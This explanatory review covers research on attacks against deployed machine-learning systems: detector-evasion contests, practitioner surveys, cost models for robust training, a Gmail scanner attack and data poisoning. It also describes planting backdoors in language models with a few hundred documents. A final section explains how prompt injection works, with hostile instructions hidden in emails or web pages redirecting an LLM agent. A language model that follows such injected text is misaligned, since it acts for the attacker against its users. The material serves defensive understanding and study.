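A 2021 contest gives a rough idea of how many queries an attacker needs to evade detection. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked to a visitor. They could send unlimited queries over 42 days, but the organisers broke ties by the number used. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

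By that measure the first team was almost twice as efficient as the third. But the third-placed contestant worked alone and had finished by day 12, while the winners were two people who finished on the last day. At an invented wage of \$300 a day and one cent per query, that contestant spent at most \$3,606 and the winners at most \$25,203. The winners would have saved \$2.88 on queries but spent up to \$21,600 more on wages. The real difference was probably smaller, since nobody recorded working hours and the winners say they waited to see how others did. The fourth team apparently automated its attack, which took many queries and probably little work.

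The query budget in a research paper is therefore a poor measure of an attack's cost when queries are cheap. It matters more on systems like those Debenedetti and colleagues considered, where the attacker can lose an account over a flagged query.

A malware contest in 2020 had a similar result. The winning defenders combined several methods, including one meant to recognise attackers who probe the detector with repeated queries, and their system stopped 77% of the malware in the attack phase. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past it and every other detector. They used an already well-known technique, hiding the malicious program inside another program.

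#### What the papers attacked instead

Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers are certainly active. About 20% reproduced parts of the pipeline beyond the model, and about 20% experimented on a real system. None of those systems was like the ones Facebook and the phishing company run, where an attacker cannot easily see what the model decided.

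Twenty-seven percent of the papers omitted cost entirely. Three gave the cost of an attack in money, but only for expenses such as projectors or queries, and none counted the attacker's working time. The gap was narrowing, however. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of papers on images fell from over 75% to about 50%, and the share that measured cost in some way rose from under 30% to over 60%. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper is legitimate on its own and that the blind spots come from what researchers collectively leave out.

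A Twitter exchange in July 2022 shows why specialists disagree about this. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part for criminals was building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale marks in common, not computing an adversarial example. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, who has researched adversarial machine learning for many years, replied that attack papers expose insecure designs and so make attacks harder.

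Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point because they had different attackers in mind. Berlin was talking about criminals who attack thousands of customers, while many papers assume one careful attacker with one target. If they are right, Sophos's priorities won't suit every company. A bank with one very valuable approval model, for example, has more reason to worry about the careful attacker.

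### What practitioners and incident records report

In the 139-person survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 people (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five of them described adversarial machine learning (AML). Six described data breaches, and four described conventional attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave no usable details.

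Two of the five were the errors in autonomous vehicles that respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The other three, about 2% of the sample, were the sabotage by workers who labelled training data, a vague report of systems retrained to give false outputs, and a case in which job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked.

The true number could be higher, because some of the nine unclear answers may have concerned AML. At least one more case appeared elsewhere in the questionnaire. While explaining a rating for membership inference, a respondent mentioned users who tested which comments triggered the abuse and spam filters, then told others what they had learned. This is black-box evasion with test queries, not membership inference. Another respondent described something like poisoning, in which a very common malware family had distorted a model, and attributed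 it to a badly configured filter.

The attackers in these accounts do not seem to have needed the research literature. In the 2022 interviews, P10 described semi-automated fraud and said the people behind it did not know about AML.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because a company had not followed established security and privacy practices. This supports practitioners who put access control first, although the researchers say only that access control "may provide some mitigation" when the attack is on the AI itself. They also warn that published reports leave out so much about the company and the application that attackers' motives are hard to study.

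Another source is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris drew eight cases from ATLAS and some well-known papers. Three were academic experiments, and three were weaknesses that outsiders found and disclosed, including one in a commercial spam filter and one in the antivirus product Cylance. The seventh was Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. Only the eighth, a tax fraud in China, was a crime in which attackers fooled a model and made money.

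This list is so short partly because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on the chatbot Tay. If attackers mostly guess, as Apruzzese and colleagues found, this rule excludes a large share of real attacks. The remaining cases help to show whether criminals use machine learning to attack machine learning, but not how often people attack it by hand.

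### When doing little is the cheaper choice

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need robust models, meaning models trained to resist adversarial inputs. They compare the expected loss per decision with and without one. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that robust training costs, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The two expected losses are

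$$\text{ordinary: } c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p$$

$$\text{robust: } (1-A+z)\,\bigl[c_n(1-p) + c_a p\bigr]$$

The first line assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The second assumes that the robust model is no more likely to get an attacked input wrong than any other input. Both assumptions favour the robust model. If an attack does no more harm than an ordinary error, the two lines are equal when z = Ap. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robust training can therefore lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points before it does more harm than good. Robust models often lose more than that, and Raff and colleagues add that training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

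The answer changes when attacks cost more than ordinary errors. Take a company that uses a model to approve refunds. All the inputs in this example are invented:

- The model makes 100,000 decisions a year with 95% accuracy, and an ordinary error costs \$10.
- Attackers make 100 of the requests.
- A robust version has 92% accuracy and costs an extra \$20,000 a year.
- Alternatively, the company can keep the ordinary model and have staff check suspicious requests. This costs \$5,000 a year and stops 80 of the 100 attacks.

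| Cost of a successful attack | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with staff checks | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 | \$50,950 | \$55,150 | \$100,000 |
| \$500 | \$99,950 | \$64,950 | \$103,920 |
| \$5,000 | \$549,950 | \$154,950 | \$139,920 |

In the first row, the company should do nothing. In the second, it should add the checks but not buy the robust model, a situation Raff and colleagues think is common. The robust model is the cheapest of the three options only in the third row, and combining it with the checks would be cheaper still, at \$112,920. A practitioner who says that AML is a low priority could be in any of these rows.

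Raff and colleagues suggest several measures that, like the staff checks, do not require a robust model. A company can require a credit card to use a service, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model every few months so that an attack stops working. They consider robust models most useful where attackers already have the model, either through an earlier break-in or because the company ships it to customers. Cylance, for example, shipped its model to customers. Researchers took the product apart and found strings of text that made a malicious file look harmless, much like the good words in the toy spam filter.

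The researchers also rate types of attack by how realistic they are for an average company. They consider evasion with black-box or gray-box access realistic, and say companies can manage the leakage of training data by adding calculated randomness to outputs. They call white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For instance, an intruder who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could simply alter the patient's record. These ratings and the values of p behind them are the researchers' judgement.

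#### Two things the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes a fixed p, but attackers come back when an attack pays. If one person finds wording that gets a \$500 refund approved and shares it online, the 100 attacks may become 1,000. The ordinary model then costs \$549,500 a year and the robust one \$139,200. A company that relies on a low p needs a way to notice when it rises. Raff and colleagues agree that p can rise, though more slowly. They write that as companies improve their conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option, so robustness belongs in long-term plans.

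The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine a company that sells a malware detector to a customer. An attacker gets past the detector, encrypts the customer's files and demands a ransom. The customer loses money, but the detector's maker may lose nothing if the contract protects it, and may even earn money by helping with the recovery. Low concern can therefore be rational for the maker even when an attack harms its customer.

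### A gradient attack that was the easier way in

Simple tricks are not always the easiest way to attack a system. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked the scanner that checks Gmail attachments. They had Gmail's permission and sent no malware to other users. Gmail uses a model to identify each file's type and send the file to a specialised scanner. A malicious file that goes to the wrong scanner is more likely to get through. The extended toy filter had the same weakness, which a spammer exploited by mixing languages to keep a message from reaching a spam filter.

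The researchers used a gradient-based method to change a handful of bytes per file, which misled the first model in about 90% of cases. They then confirmed with Gmail's staff that such files could pass the whole system. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious, so in this case the academic method was easier than the traditional one.

The attack was easy because Google had published the model and Gmail ran it with the same parameters, which gave anyone white-box access. The model's developers had said publicly that they had not designed it to resist attacks, but Gmail adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools. Google has since deployed a defence that Nasr and colleagues helped to develop. Against this defence, a well-equipped attacker needed almost four times as many changes and succeeded only about one time in five.

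The study shows that the attack was possible, not that criminals had used it. Nasr and colleagues say that very few real attackers have used gradients to harm a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper on detecting network intrusions, calls such attacks impractical in its field. Its reasons are that outsiders cannot see the model's gradients, that they cannot query the model, and that the features of network traffic depend on each other too much for an attacker to change them freely. The first two obstacles would not have protected Gmail. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it adds no new evidence on that point.

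### "Nobody can reach our training data"

This was the most common reason for dismissing poisoning in the 139-person survey. Raff and colleagues give that reason some support. They call poisoning unrealistic for the average company and argue that an attacker who must change a lot of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere.

Work on public data has weakened both arguments. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how to poison large collections of web images without breaking into anything. Such a collection is often a list of web addresses, and some of the domains on it have expired. Anyone who buys one of these domains controls what people later download from it. An attacker could gain control of 0.01% of one collection this way for about \$60.

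At the time it was unclear whether such a small share would do much damage to a very large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, suggests that it could, since 250 documents were enough to plant backdoors. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 43 times as many as the smallest. If the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

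They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning result matters more to most companies, which often fine-tune large language models but rarely train one from scratch. A company that adds ten times as much clean data to dilute any poison may gain much less protection than it expects. The experiments covered only language models, so they do not show how many poisoned records would plant a backdoor in a small fraud model.

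A company that produces all its own data, as in the clinical studies, can still reasonably dismiss the risk of outsiders poisoning its model. That reasoning doesn't hold if the company collects text from the web, retrains on what users submit or starts from somebody else's model.

Raff and colleagues recommend a digital signature on each example and its label, so that the company notices any later change. This protects the finished data set, but if a spammer's message already contains the trigger "qzx" and is labeled "legitimate" when it arrives, the company will sign it too.

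### "No attacker would bother"

The fraud in China is the clearest counterexample. Raff and colleagues describe how criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (artificial videos of real people) to get past the face recognition in a government tax system and obtain \$77 million with false invoices. The criminals did not need to know how the model worked. Raff and colleagues say the government could have avoided much of the risk by requiring fingerprints or in-person registration.

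Other motives in the records are smaller and more varied. Spammers and phishers want money, and the job seekers wanted interviews. The people who tested abuse filters wanted to post their comments, and the labellers feared losing their work to automation. The Twitter users who taught Tay to post abuse had nothing obvious to gain. Practitioners who picture an attacker as a skilled criminal will overlook most of these people, who were often ordinary users or employees.

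For most of these attackers, a model's decision affected something they cared about. A company can therefore test whether its low concern is justified by listing who would benefit if its model gave a wrong answer. The list may be empty if the model predicts when a factory's own machines need repair, but if it ranks job applications, the list includes every applicant. Raff and colleagues think governments, banks and companies that supply models to others have the most reason to worry. Hospitals seem to have less reason for now, because criminals can make money from them more easily by encrypting their files and demanding a ransom.

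The case for low concern is stronger for model stealing. In one of the eight cases, an experiment, researchers copied a translation model by querying it, but only for one pair of languages. Commercial services handle over 100 languages, so an attacker would have to repeat the attack about 5,000 times to copy a whole service. Raff and colleagues reasonably conclude that a competitor might as well build its own.

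People other than competitors also want copies of models. In another case that Raff and colleagues discuss, researchers built an imitation of Proofpoint's commercial spam filter from information the filter left in emails, and used it to work out how to get messages past the original. The copy only had to be good enough to test messages on. They consider the risk low because other parts of the filtering system were still working, not because attackers had no reason to copy the filter.

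### "We have seen none"

The strength of this argument depends on how likely the company was to notice an attack. Suppose it detects one attack in ten, which is again an invented figure. After ten attacks, the probability that it has seen none is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and it would take 29 attacks to bring this below 5%. A clean record is therefore nearly worthless as evidence without good monitoring. If the company detected nine attacks in ten, the probability would fall to 1% after two attacks, and a clean record would be strong evidence that it had rarely been attacked.

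Attacks on models are hard to notice because a successful evasion looks like an ordinary error, and queries that steal a model look like ordinary use. Boulila and colleagues could study only phishing emails that recipients had reported, so their sample would not have included emails that fooled both the filters and the recipient.

A company that notices a security incident may not know what it has seen or whom to tell. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that there were still no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents, and proposed a scheme for classifying them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists model theft and adversarial inputs among the incidents that still lack clear ways to detect them or identify who was responsible. The small number of cases in public databases therefore reflects limited reporting as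 much as it reflects what attackers are doing.

Consistent with this explanation, respondents in the 139-person survey who had seen a circumvention also reported more protective measures, such as documentation and incident response plans. The experience may have made them more careful, or organisations with more measures may notice more circumventions. In the second case, many of the organisations that have seen none are not looking. The survey cannot separate the two explanations because it recorded circumventions and measures at the same time.

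None of this shows that hidden attacks are common. To estimate how common they are, a company can have people carefully recheck a random sample of the model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues also recommend. In the refund example, suppose staff recheck 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions and can recognise an attack when they see one. If they find none, the company can be 95% confident that there were fewer than about 300 attacks that year.

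If each attack costs \$500, a clean sample of 1,000 decisions is too small to justify leaving out staff checks on suspicious requests, because the checks pay for themselves at 13 attacks a year. To rule out that many attacks, the company would have to recheck more than 20,000 decisions, and it would be cheaper to introduce the checks without waiting for proof. If each attack costs \$10, the checks pay for themselves only if there are more than 625 attacks a year, and the same sample would justify leaving them out.

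## What keeps practitioners from learning about, testing for and defending against attacks?

None of the 21 data scientists and engineers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed reported watching their models for attacks, although rechecking a sample of a model's decisions takes little besides staff time. Only one had tested a model against an attacker before release, and only one had put a defence in place. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning (AML).

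Mink and colleagues looked for causes at three stages: coming across AML, judging whether it threatens one's own systems, and getting a defence built. The participants were 23 to 37 years old, lived on five continents and worked on anything from house prices to military intelligence. People who look for work on a freelancing platform may have less contact with a company's security staff than other employees do, so the study is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how many companies face them.

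### Why few people come across the subject

No one can keep up with all the new material in machine learning, so participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which almost never included AML. Only one participant, a data scientist who worked as a defence contractor, recalled being assigned a task that explicitly included it. This person saw attacks "all the time" but said that AML "sounds like a boogeyman to a lot of engineers". Even defence clients often didn't ask for protection, and the contractor's team had to persuade data suppliers that the attacks were real.

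Participants thought that the clients and managers who set the requirements were unlikely to know about AML either. A team that has never heard of AML will therefore seldom get a request that requires learning about it.

Company training covered passwords, access to data and phishing, but not attacks on machine learning. One engineer had taken certification courses mainly to convince "big clients" that the company cared about privacy, so pressure from customers can make people study. But Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning that a client could have demanded.

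Three participants had learned about AML at university, all in master's programmes. Two of their courses consisted largely of reading papers, and the third covered AML in two or three lectures on data privacy. All three could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. No participant had come across AML in an online course, although many had learned much of their machine learning that way.

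Practitioners who tried to teach themselves found academic papers too hard and podcasts too shallow. The defence contractor guessed that one practitioner in ten could read an academic paper. A data scientist who built summaries of contracts had to read papers three or four times because the papers started at a high level without explaining the basics. Another, who forecast sales, had heard on a podcast about people fooling image detectors, but only by chance and never in connection with work. Podcasts also tended to describe attacks without explaining how to defend against them.

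Seven of the 12 professionals in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues kept up with threats to machine learning, mostly through social media, and one mentioned reading the proceedings of a research conference.

Colleagues could have helped, since participants relied on them to recommend courses and explain difficult papers. But only the defence contractor worked with specialists in machine learning security. One company held lunchtime talks and wanted unusual topics, but an engineer there told the interviewer that nobody had ever spoken about security.

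Some participants also saw little reason to look into attacks on models, because they knew their data was sensitive but did not think a model trained on it could be. A data scientist in the car industry said that the data must not leak but that there was nothing "specific to models" to worry about. This is wrong, because membership inference lets an attacker learn about the data by querying the model. After Mink and colleagues explained AML, several participants wanted to learn more, while others still considered it outside their field.

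### Tests that look for accidents

Nearly all participants measured how well their models performed, but the usual measures count errors on ordinary inputs, not on inputs that someone has chosen to cause an error, such as a message containing a backdoor's trigger.

Some teams went further and tried to make their models fail. The data scientist in the car industry invited colleagues to enter anything they liked and promised "a treat if you can break the model". Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Mink and colleagues think such tests are unlikely to reveal more sophisticated attacks, such as gradient-based ones.

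The tests may be worth more than that. The phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied mostly used simple tricks, and a colleague playing with the toy filter could easily find one, such as two office terms that get spam through. The tests mainly lack an attacker's goal, because any error wins the treat, even one an attacker couldn't profit from. A team would learn more about its risk by asking colleagues to get a false refund approved than by trying negative numbers.

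Some participants watched a model's performance once it was running. One engineer compared current data with data from a month earlier, and a speech researcher investigated when a client reported errors. These checks can reveal an attack that changes the model's behaviour for many people. For example, if someone poisoned the toy filter so that it blocked colleagues' notes, users would soon complain.

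They are much less likely to reveal evasion. In the refund example from the previous section, 100 successful attacks among 100,000 decisions raise the error rate from 5.0% to 5.1%. At \$500 each, the attacks cost \$50,000, but the change is too small to stand out on a chart, and people who receive false refunds do not complain. Mink and colleagues therefore recommend that companies start with lightweight monitoring for attacks, which barely affects the model's performance and helps them decide whether they need anything more.

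Practitioners who know about adversarial machine learning can still misjudge the risk. The engineer who thought adversarial examples required access to the back end did, and so did the bank's manager who relied on the security team.

### Work that belongs to nobody

A backdoor spans several steps of the pipeline, so if a different team handles each step, no team sees the whole attack. Several participants in Mink and colleagues' study regarded the data they received as internal and safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

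Practitioners often had just as little contact with security staff. The bank's manager had never worked on a project with the information security team and said the two groups lived in "two different sets of worlds".

When the interviewers asked who should protect the models, participants usually named someone else. An engineer with 14 years' experience assigned the job to a security programmer, a data scientist in real estate to the web developers, and an analyst in government finance to the IT staff. They did so whether or not the people they named knew anything about machine learning. Only one participant in the study had a team dedicated to adversarial machine learning.

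A few people acted without being told to. One software engineer had removed private information from a data set "just because I thought it should be", yet said that the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. An employer cannot rely on personal conscience to protect every data set.

#### Time, money and accuracy

Participants who liked the idea of defences still expected other goals to take priority. The engineer with 14 years' experience said projects were so short that there was "no time nor energy" for security. The defence contractor estimated that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year.

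Practitioners disagreed about whether to give up accuracy for security. The analyst in government finance thought a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy because it would lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt. The engineer thought customers would accept a less accurate model if an attack could otherwise ruin the project. About two thirds of Kakkad and colleagues' respondents expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy.

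Refusing to give up accuracy may be the right decision, although Mink and colleagues treat it as a barrier. Raff and colleagues calculate that a robust model is worth the lost accuracy only if attacks are frequent or damaging enough, so the analyst and the engineer could both be right about their own cases. But a company cannot do this calculation without some idea of how many attacks it faces and how many succeed, and hardly any of these participants had tested or monitored their models to find out.

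Even practitioners who were willing to defend their models did not know where to find a defence. Several free toolkits existed, but no participant had heard of any of them. One would have looked for a Python package, and another would have looked in the functions of Google Cloud. An engineer working on automatic transcription said reproducing a paper's results was "never straightforward". Many hoped the libraries they already used would include defences, and some of the security analysts in Kumar and colleagues' study believed that such libraries already did.

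### How much did practitioners know?

In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) tried to quantify awareness with an unpaid online survey, which they advertised through their research institutes, LinkedIn and Reddit between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 finished the survey, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. (Kakkad and colleagues wrongly give the figure as 72.) Most respondents worked in Europe, and 59% had one to three years' experience. The introduction said that the survey was about security, so people interested in security were probably more likely to take part.

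The researchers ran a pilot in which 41 practitioners and 32 students described threats and defences in their own words. They drew up a list of four attacks and 14 defences from the answers. In the main survey, respondents marked each item as unfamiliar, familiar or something they had implemented.

Factor analysis turned the answers into a single score. The method looks for a hidden quantity that would explain why some answers go together. If people who know about poisoning also tend to know about evasion and watermarking, one underlying quantity may be responsible, and Boenisch and colleagues called it awareness. They kept the 13 items that followed this quantity closely enough and dropped the other five. Raw scores f ran from −1.55 to 2.21, and the researchers rescaled them:

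$$\text{awareness} = \frac{f + 1.55}{2.21 + 1.55}$$

The awareness scale runs from 0 for the least aware respondent to 1 for the most aware. The median score was 0.39, and a quarter of the respondents scored below 0.17.

Boenisch and colleagues conclude that awareness was relatively low, but their score cannot show this because it is scaled so that the lowest respondent gets 0 and the highest gets 1. A survey of 83 leading adversarial machine learning researchers would also produce scores from 0 to 1. The median also depends heavily on the highest scorer. A median of 0.39 corresponds to a raw score of about −0.09. If the highest raw score had been 1.5 instead of 2.21, the same median respondent would have scored 0.48 without knowing more.

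The choice of items is also odd for a measure of AML knowledge. The five dropped items include adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, even though it is one of the main defences against evasion. The items kept include access control, which belongs to conventional security, and ensemble learning, a general technique for combining several models.

The plain counts are better evidence. Each of the four attacks was familiar to more than half of the respondents, but 24% had never heard of any of them. Up to half had implemented general measures such as access control or checks on where data came from. Most were unfamiliar with privacy techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calculated randomness to limit what a model reveals about any one person.

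Awareness was more clearly linked to experience than to education. Years of work with machine learning correlated with the awareness score at 0.36, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Respondents who built their own models or tools scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. The level of someone's degree made no detectable difference, and only 30% said they had learned about the subject at university, compared with 73.5% who said they had learned through practice. Part of the link with experience may come from how the score was calculated. Implementing a defence probably counted for more than having heard of it, which would give people who had worked longer more chances to earn points.

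#### Responsibility and legal duties

The survey's findings on responsibility are less bleak than the interviews'. At most respondents' workplaces, someone was responsible for the models' security, although some companies of every size had no one. Survey respondents worked in large firms more often than interviewees did, which may explain some of the difference. The answers also don't show whether the responsible person knew about AML. Several respondents named the IT department, and some of Mink and colleagues' participants also passed the problem to IT.

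Boenisch and colleagues also asked the 64 respondents in EU countries how an existing legal requirement, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation on privacy, had changed their machine learning work. Most reported no change. The others mainly reported changes in how their companies stored, anonymised and documented data, and rarely in how they built models. One person had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. If the law required AML defences only as part of a general duty to keep data secure, companies might respond in the same way.

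### Do people who know more worry more?

If ignorance explains low concern, people who know about the attacks should be more worried about them. Five studies allow some kind of comparison, and their results differ.

| Study | What people knew | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues, 15 interviews | AML courses or self-study | How they spoke about attacks | No clear link |
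| Boenisch and colleagues, 83 people | Awareness score | How important they found the security of their models | No link |
| Grosse and colleagues, 139 people | Whether they had taken an AML course | Relevance of each attack, and protective measures | Both higher with a course |
| Grosse and colleagues, 271 people | Knowledge of AI security | What third parties could access | No link |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 12 people | Experience and education in three fields | How relevant they found security to machine learning | Reported a link, but the tests do not support it |

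Some of the disagreement comes from the differences shown in the third column. Sixty-five percent of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents called the security of their models important or very important. That is easier to say in a survey about security than how relevant a particular attack is, which requires respondents to think more about their own systems.

Access settings are an even less direct sign of how worried practitioners are. A company that sells predictions has to let customers query its model, however much its engineers know about model stealing, and the respondents may not have chosen the settings themselves. Grosse and colleagues' result therefore does not contradict the idea that knowledge makes people more worried.

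The 15 interviews offer only individual cases, which give mixed evidence on whether education helps practitioners understand attacks. P12 had taken a course in adversarial machine learning but misunderstood poisoning, while P9 had studied neither field but understood model stealing. P10, who was alert to attacks, never returned the background questionnaire, so P10's education is unknown. Bieringer and colleagues left the role of education to future work.

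#### The survey of 139 people

The best evidence for a link is that the 40 respondents who told Grosse and colleagues they had taken a lecture or intensive course in AML rated every real attack higher, on average, than the other 99 did.

| | Took an AML course (40) | Did not (99) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.88 | 2.17 |
| Evasion | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Backdoor | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Membership inference | 2.40 | 1.42 |
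| Model stealing | 2.35 | 1.44 |
| Invented threat | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Protective measures in place (out of 7) | 3.45 | 2.72 |

The differences were statistically significant for all five real attacks but not for the invented threat, which suggests that a course doesn't simply make people afraid of anything that sounds technical. The two groups had also seen about the same number of circumventions of their own systems, so bad experiences don't explain the higher ratings.

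But the averages also count missing ratings, some of them apparently as negative numbers, and people without a course were probably more likely to answer "I don't know". Suppose everyone who rates an attack gives it a 3, and every missing rating counts as −1. If 10% of one group and 25% of the other don't know, the averages are 2.6 and 2.0, even though nobody is more worried than anyone else. The real differences are somewhat larger, but missing ratings could account for a good part of them.

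The result for protective measures is weaker than it looks in the main text, where Grosse and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0024. The appendix gives 0.05 for the same comparison, and the printed test statistic agrees with the appendix. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real link. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is borderline.

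Three other factors predicted the number of measures more clearly. Respondents reported more measures if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected an attack in the next 12 months, or had machine learning projects at a more advanced stage, which the researchers call AI maturity. The number of employees made no difference.

Maturity had the lowest p-value of the three, at 0.004. A simple explanation is that the list of measures included documentation, guidelines, incident response and human review, which companies tend to add once customers depend on a model, whether or not anyone there has heard of AML. Grosse and colleagues did not include AML knowledge in the same analysis as maturity, so people who had taken a course may have worked on more mature projects, and the course itself might have added nothing.

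#### The survey of 12 people

Kakkad and colleagues report an "expertise effect", in which people with a background in cybersecurity are more concerned about adversarial machine learning. Their paper appeared in February 2026, but they recruited some of the participants at a conference in 2023. They compared six features of participants' backgrounds with how relevant participants found security to machine learning, and called three of the results significant.

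Six tests on 12 people are likely to mislead. If no real link exists and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will give a p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.008. Of the three results, with printed p-values of 0.017, 0.035 and 0.001, only the last, which concerns education in privacy, would meet that threshold.

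That value is an arithmetical mistake, since the formula printed in the appendix gives 0.177. There is also a more basic error, which affects all the tests. The answers on education in cybersecurity show what went wrong:

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had studied cybersecurity | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Had not | 3 | 1 | 1 |

There are 792 ways to pick which seven of the 12 answers came from the people who had studied cybersecurity, and 28 of them produce exactly this table. Dividing 28 by 792 gives 0.035, the value that Kakkad and colleagues report. But the test they name, Fisher's exact test, also has to count every table that is less likely than the observed one:

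$$p = \frac{28 + 21 + 7 + 1}{792} = 0.072$$

Done correctly, the test gives 0.73 for education in privacy and 0.80 for work experience in cybersecurity. None of the three results is significant, even without a correction for the number of tests.

In the table, only one of the seven people who had studied cybersecurity called security extremely relevant, compared with three of the five who had not. This doesn't suggest that expertise increases concern, but the sample is too small to show that education reduces it.

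### Does knowledge cause concern, or concern knowledge?

Even a correctly calculated link between knowledge and concern would not show whether knowledge causes concern, because each survey measured both only once. A course may make people worry about attacks, but people who already worry may also sign up for the course. Grosse and colleagues compare this to a chicken-and-egg problem.

A person's job could lead them both to take a course on adversarial machine learning (AML) and to worry about attacks. In the survey of 139 people, those who worked in IT security companies rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference as more relevant than other respondents did. Their employers may also have been more likely to send them on an AML course. If so, the survey would show a link between courses and concern even if the courses had changed nobody's mind.

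The interviews came closer to an experiment, since the researchers explained attacks and saw how participants reacted. Some of Bieringer and colleagues' participants felt insecure afterwards, and some of Mink and colleagues' wanted to learn more. But people may express concern because the interviewer seems to care about the topic, and nobody checked a few months later whether participants had changed anything at work. A better test would be to teach AML to a random half of a group of practitioners and later compare what the two halves had done to their systems.

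Research on ordinary software suggests that teaching may not be enough. Boenisch and colleagues cite coding studies by Alena Naiakshina and colleagues, in which computer science students used significantly more security measures only when the researchers explicitly asked them to. Students who knew about secure practices did not always write secure programs. If practitioners behave the same way, an employer who wants a model tested against attackers will have to assign the work as well as provide training.

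## What do practitioners believe about attacks on language models and agents?

The studies described so far mostly concern models with one fixed task, such as classifying images or scoring transactions. A language model's task depends on the text it is given, and this changes what an attacker needs.

Suppose the company with the toy spam filter replaces it with a language model and puts the instruction "Label this message as spam or legitimate" before every incoming email. The old filter multiplied the sender's word counts by weights the sender could not change, but the model receives the company's instruction and the sender's email as a single piece of text. A spammer can therefore include a sentence that reads like another instruction. If the model follows it, the spammer doesn't need to find out which words are harmless.

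This is prompt injection. Ordinary software keeps its code apart from the data it processes, but nothing enforces such a boundary inside an agent, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They describe a successful injection of instructions as

$$\text{LLM}(I,\ (D_T,\ D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \,\|\, D_A,\ (D_T,\ D_U))$$

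Here $I$ stands for the instructions and $D_T$ for trusted data, such as the sender's address as the email service recorded it. $D_U$ is data that outsiders can write, such as the body of the email, and $D_A$ is the attacker's text. The double bar means one text is embedded in another. The attack has worked if the model's output is nearly the same when the attacker's text is in the email as when it is among the instructions.

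Many companies also rent their language model from a provider. As with other rented models, they cannot fix its weaknesses, but they decide what text it receives and what actions its output can trigger. Unless they fine-tune it, they have no training data of their own to protect from poisoning.

### Who writes the malicious text

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks a chatbot by typing something that makes it break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks by leaving text in a web page, document or email that the system later processes for somebody else.

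| | The user attacks | A third party attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text enters | The user's own message | A web page, document, email or tool output |
| What the attacker needs | A way to use the product | A way to publish or send text that the product will process |
| Likely victim | The company that runs the product | The user, whose data and permissions the agent has |
| Effect of requiring a login | Keeps strangers out | None |

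Choi and colleagues describe the third-party attacker that research usually assumes, who can post a review or send an email but cannot edit the developer's instructions or the user's request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likewise assumes an outsider with black-box knowledge and no access to the conversation between user and agent.

The fact that outsiders cannot query a model is therefore a weaker reason for low concern, as it was for private models that read incoming emails. A private model that summarises customer complaints would probably count as closed in a survey question about third-party access, even though customers write the text it reads.

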